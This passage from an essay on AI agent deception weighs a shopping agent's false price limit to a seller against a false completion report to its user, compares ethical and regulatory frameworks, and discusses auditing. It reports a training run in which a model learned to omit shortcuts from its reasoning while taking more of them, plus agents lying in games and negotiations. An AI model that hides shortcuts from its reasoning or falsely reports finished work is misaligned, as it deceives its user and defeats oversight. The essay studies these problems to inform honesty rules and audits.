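Many models write out their reasoning as they work, so a developer can examine that reasoning as well as the final answer. Anca Dragan, who once planned feints for robot arms, and a colleague at Google have reported one way this evidence can become less reliable. Their company post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning about taking shortcuts.

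Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small run that was not part of any model Google released. Over the run, mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs that the model was taking them rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

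When the model leaves a shortcut out of its reasoning, that is closer to an omission than to a lie. It becomes something like the false report if the model then tells a user that it did the job as asked. But the finding means that a supervisor can't assume the model took no shortcuts just because its reasoning mentions none.

In another way, discovery is easier than it was with robots. The stolen-bicycle register records failed requests, and the agent's software can record every request the agent sends. The woman is unlikely to look at either record, but an auditor could.

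### The two statements under each framework

The table applies each framework to the false limit and the false report. It assumes that the seller believed the false limit.

| Framework | False limit, told to the seller | False report, told to the user | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond and Robinson's definition | Deception if the agent benefits from the saving | Deception if the agent benefits from seeming finished | No |
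| Traditional definition | Deception, if an agent can have intentions | Deception, if the agent also knew the check had failed | No |
| Danaher's definition | Doubtful where sellers expect buyers to bluff | Deception if it serves an ulterior end | Partly |
| Ward and colleagues' definition | Deception if the agent said it to get the lower price | Deception if the agent said it to get her approval | No |
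| *AI Deception* | Deception | Deception | No |
| Wagner–Arkin test | Not warranted | Warranted if the agent gains from her approval | Yes, but the wrong way round |
| Consent or open rivalry, as for feints | Acceptable where both sides expect bluffing | Unacceptable | Yes |
| Military rules, by analogy | A ruse | Like misleading Congress | Yes |
| Shim and Arkin's taxonomy | A person deceived by behaviour, for the robot's side | The same type | No |
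| Isaac and Bridewell's motives | Depends on why the agent said it | Depends on why the agent said it | Only if someone knows the motives |
| Matthias's conditions | Fails, because it doesn't help the seller | Fails, because it doesn't help the user | No |
| Sharkey and Sharkey's harms | A slightly lower price | Perhaps the loss of €700 | By the size of the harm |
| Danaher on betrayal | No betrayal | Betrayal if the agent owes her loyalty | Yes |
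| The EU's ban on harmful deception | Probably legal | Legal unless her loss counts as significant | Barely |
| Anthropic's constitution | Forbidden | Forbidden | No |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Not directly covered | Forbidden | Yes |

The scale of humanlike design does not apply to either statement, since neither depends on the agent seeming human. The engineering standards help more with detecting the false report than with judging it, because a log of the agent's requests would show that the report was false.

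The Wagner–Arkin test gives the strangest result, because it rules out a false limit that would get the agent a better price. Suppose the seller would accept €600. If both sides give way, they trade at €750. If only one side insists on a better price, that side improves its price by €50, and if both insist, there is no sale. The agent's interdependence with the seller is then 0.97 and their correspondence is 0.54, which is too high to meet the test's requirement of conflicting interests. Yet a seller who believed the false limit would drop the price from €750 to €700. Haggling has the same structure as Chicken, where the test also missed a bluff that benefited the bluffer.

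Suppose that training has given the agent a reason to seek the user's approval, and that buying an unchecked bicycle is as bad for her as her approval is good for the agent. Interdependence is then 1 and correspondence is −1, so under the test the situation warrants the false report. If the agent's outcomes were identical to the user's, correspondence would be +1 and the test would rule the false report out. A designer would enter the second set of numbers and might believe them, but training may have produced something closer to the first set, and the model contains no table of outcomes to inspect.

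Most of the definitions don't distinguish between the two statements. This isn't a flaw, because they only define what counts as deception. The frameworks that distinguish between the statements sensibly all depend on the relationship between the agent and the person it misleads. The seller is negotiating the price against the user and can refuse the offer. The user gave the agent the job because she doesn't want to do it herself, and she relies on its report to decide whether to buy.

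The seller is a rival only over the price, just as the driver who wants the same parking space is a rival only over the space. The seller's position therefore justifies, at most, deceiving him about the price. If the agent falsely told him that the manufacturer had recalled his bicycle because its battery might catch fire, it would be misleading him about his own safety, which would be unfair however experienced he was at haggling.

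Danaher's argument about betrayal needs some adjustment for general-purpose agents. A woman who uses a shopping agent twice a year hardly has a thick relation with it, so his strict rule for companion robots would not protect her. He also considers treating robots like lawyers or trustees, which fits this case much better, because someone who buys things on your behalf owes you an accurate account of what they did, whether or not you are friends.

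### The case for a flat honesty rule

Hardly anyone would defend an agent that gives its principal a false report, so the dispute is over whether an agent may state a false limit in a negotiation. A flat honesty rule would forbid an agent to sincerely assert anything it believes is false, to anyone. Permission by role would let it do so in roles where people accept bluffing, such as negotiating, but never to its own principal.

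The flat rule is easier to check because an auditor only has to compare what the agent said with the information it had. Under permission by role, the auditor must also find out who was listening, what they had accepted, and whether the agent was still in its role.

Permission to lie may also lead to more lying than anyone intended. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents in a game announced they would do next with what they did. The share of dishonest announcements was 44% without permission to lie and 65% with it. Most of the increase came from agents that named one target and attacked another. Some of these agents may have changed plans between turns, but that could have happened in both conditions, so it doesn't easily explain the difference.

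The 44% should also concern supporters of the flat rule, because leaving out permission to lie did not make these agents honest. Writing a prohibition into an agent's instructions might not be enough either. A developer would have to train for honesty and test for it.

The flat rule may not disadvantage users much. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that dishonesty did not get their untrained agents better deals. Zhu and colleagues found that lying more than the other side was associated with only a slightly larger share of the gains.

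Users can often get the same advantage honestly. The woman could authorise the agent to spend €700 and tell it to check with her if the seller refuses. The agent could then truthfully say, "I can't go above €700 without asking her." People who buy through a representative often do this. It is slower than lying, and the seller can guess that she might pay more, but he can base his decision on a true statement.

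### The case for permission by role

The flat rule puts users at a disadvantage against sellers who bluff, and users have not agreed to this. Wealthy buyers can hire human negotiators who bluff within the customs of their trade, so it seems unfair to give everyone else a representative that is not allowed to bluff.

Supporters can also deny that the false limit wrongs anyone. If both sides are like Carson's hardened negotiators, and neither relies on the other's claims, the flat rule forbids a harmless custom.

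Even the flat rule needs an exception for play. *Poker Arena* (2026) tests language models at poker and gives higher scores to models that bluff deliberately and at good moments, which players accept as part of the game. A model that follows the flat rule must therefore be able to tell a poker game from a report to its user, and supporters of further exceptions may ask why it can't also recognise a negotiation.

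The model may well recognise such a negotiation, but the seller may not know what kind he is in. Poker players have all chosen to play the same game, whereas someone selling a bicycle online may never have haggled, and is not one of Carson's hardened negotiators. A role can permit deception only if the people who may be deceived know about the role, and an agent that meets thousands of strangers can't assume that they do.

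A better argument for permission by role is that the flat rule also requires the kind of judgement about context it was meant to avoid. The agents in the bargaining study mostly avoided outright lies and misled each other in other ways. To catch this, the rule must also cover misleading truths, as Anthropic's does. The auditor then has to judge what the listener was likely to conclude, which depends on the setting and its customs.

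The flat rule against lying, extended to cover misleading truths, seems the better default for agents that deal with the public. Stating a false limit gains the user little, she has an honest alternative, and many sellers have not agreed to bluffing. Permitting deception by role is reasonable where everyone involved has accepted bluffing beforehand.

That condition also helps when principals conflict, because only the person who would be deceived can give up the claim to an honest answer. The woman can't give up the seller's claim, so her instruction to bluff is not enough. The marketplace can't give up her claim, so it has no authority to let the agent mislead her about the price.

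### Agents on both sides

Soon the seller may have an agent too. Deception matters no less when one machine deceives another. As with the false medical convoy, the software's owner set it to act on messages from other people, and the owner loses money if those messages are false.

Both owners can lose when an agent makes a false claim. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes a conversation in which a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller failed to agree after a false claim about costs. At the last price on offer, the seller would have gained 3.6 and the buyer 0.6, but the seller refused and both got nothing. Such failures were rare in the bargaining study, where at least 97.5% of trials in every condition ended in a deal. However, a deal was always possible in those trials, and real agents will often be unsure whether one is.

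Avoiding lies may not be enough to protect other agents. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes a game in which only some agents knew which room was deadly. At least one uninformed agent entered that room in 94% of runs. The rate was about the same whether the informed agents lied or behaved honestly, unless they openly disclosed the danger. GPT-5.6 Luna's most common honest behaviour, seen in 27% of its informed runs, was to steer others away without saying why, and this made little difference to the outcome.

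A bargaining agent doesn't have to reveal its user's budget to the other side. But if it is selling a bicycle that it knows has faulty brakes, politely hinting that the buyer should look elsewhere isn't enough. An agent can obey a rule against false statements without mentioning the brakes, so an honesty rule for agents needs a separate duty to disclose serious dangers.

### One habit in millions of conversations

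A human buyer who bluffs about a spending limit affects a few sellers, but a developer who allows AI agents to do the same may put that bluff into millions of negotiations. If each seller loses €50, a million sales would move €50 million from sellers to buyers. A robot framework that judges one encounter at a time would not account for this cumulative effect.

The advantage wouldn't last, because sellers would learn the habit. If an agent always names a limit €200 below the real one, sellers who recognise the agent can add the €200 back, much as Dragan's participants learned to read a disc that always feinted. If sellers can't tell which buyers use that agent, they will trust every buyer's stated limit less. A buyer who really has only €700 might then fail to get a bicycle that the seller would have sold for €650.

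When a buyer and a seller use the same company's agent, the company has a conflict of interest, because its bargaining policy helps decide how two of its customers divide the gain. A human lawyer who represented both sides would have to deal with this conflict openly. A company that allowed its agent to bluff for either side would at least need to tell both of them.

Because an agent can be copied many times, its record also has to be better than a human assistant's. Suppose an agent makes a false report once in every 1,000 tasks, which would be an excellent record for a human. Over ten million tasks a day, that rate would produce 10,000 false reports daily. Someone who gave the agent three tasks a week would receive one about every six years and would probably not notice, so users' complaints are a poor measure of the problem.

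### Who could approve or audit a bluff

The U.S. Army requires a deception plan to be approved by people who aren't carrying it out. For the shopping agent, neither the user nor the developer is well suited to approve a bluff, because the user gains from it and the developer wants to please the user. The marketplace would be a better approver because it deals with both sides. It could announce that agents may bluff only about price limits, and let sellers refuse to deal with agents that bluff. This approval wouldn't cover inventing a rival buyer, just as approval of a military deception plan wouldn't cover a new kind of decoy that a robot came up with.

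However, the marketplace has its own interest in the price, so someone else should review its rules. A company could grade each kind of bluff before allowing it, using risk levels like those Starace and colleagues proposed for research. Even a trivial bluff about price might then require outside review because of the number of people affected. That seems right for a single review of the policy, though reviewing every bicycle sale would be absurd.

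The false limit is fairly easy to audit, because a program could compare the real limit in the user's instructions with the false one in the message to the seller. *Poker Arena* does something similar. It counts a bet as a bluff if it is made after the first shared cards are dealt and the player's hand is worth less than 35% of the pot on average. A second model then reads the player's reasoning to judge whether the bluff was deliberate.

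An auditor should be wary of copying the second step. In poker, a model that bluffs without saying so in its reasoning gets a lower score, because the bluff looks accidental. For an agent with real users, a false statement that its reasoning never mentions may be more worrying, and Google's training run showed that models can learn to leave such statements out of their reasoning. Good audits would rely on records that the agent doesn't write, such as the register's log of failed requests.

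Running many copies of an agent multiplies false reports, but it also makes them easier to find for anyone who can see many tasks at once. If the company repeated the checks on one task in 200, it would review 50,000 of the ten million tasks each day and find about 50 false reports. It would have enough to study within a day, while the user would have waited six years to encounter one. The company would also have an incentive to keep the false reports to itself, so an outside auditor would need access to the same records.
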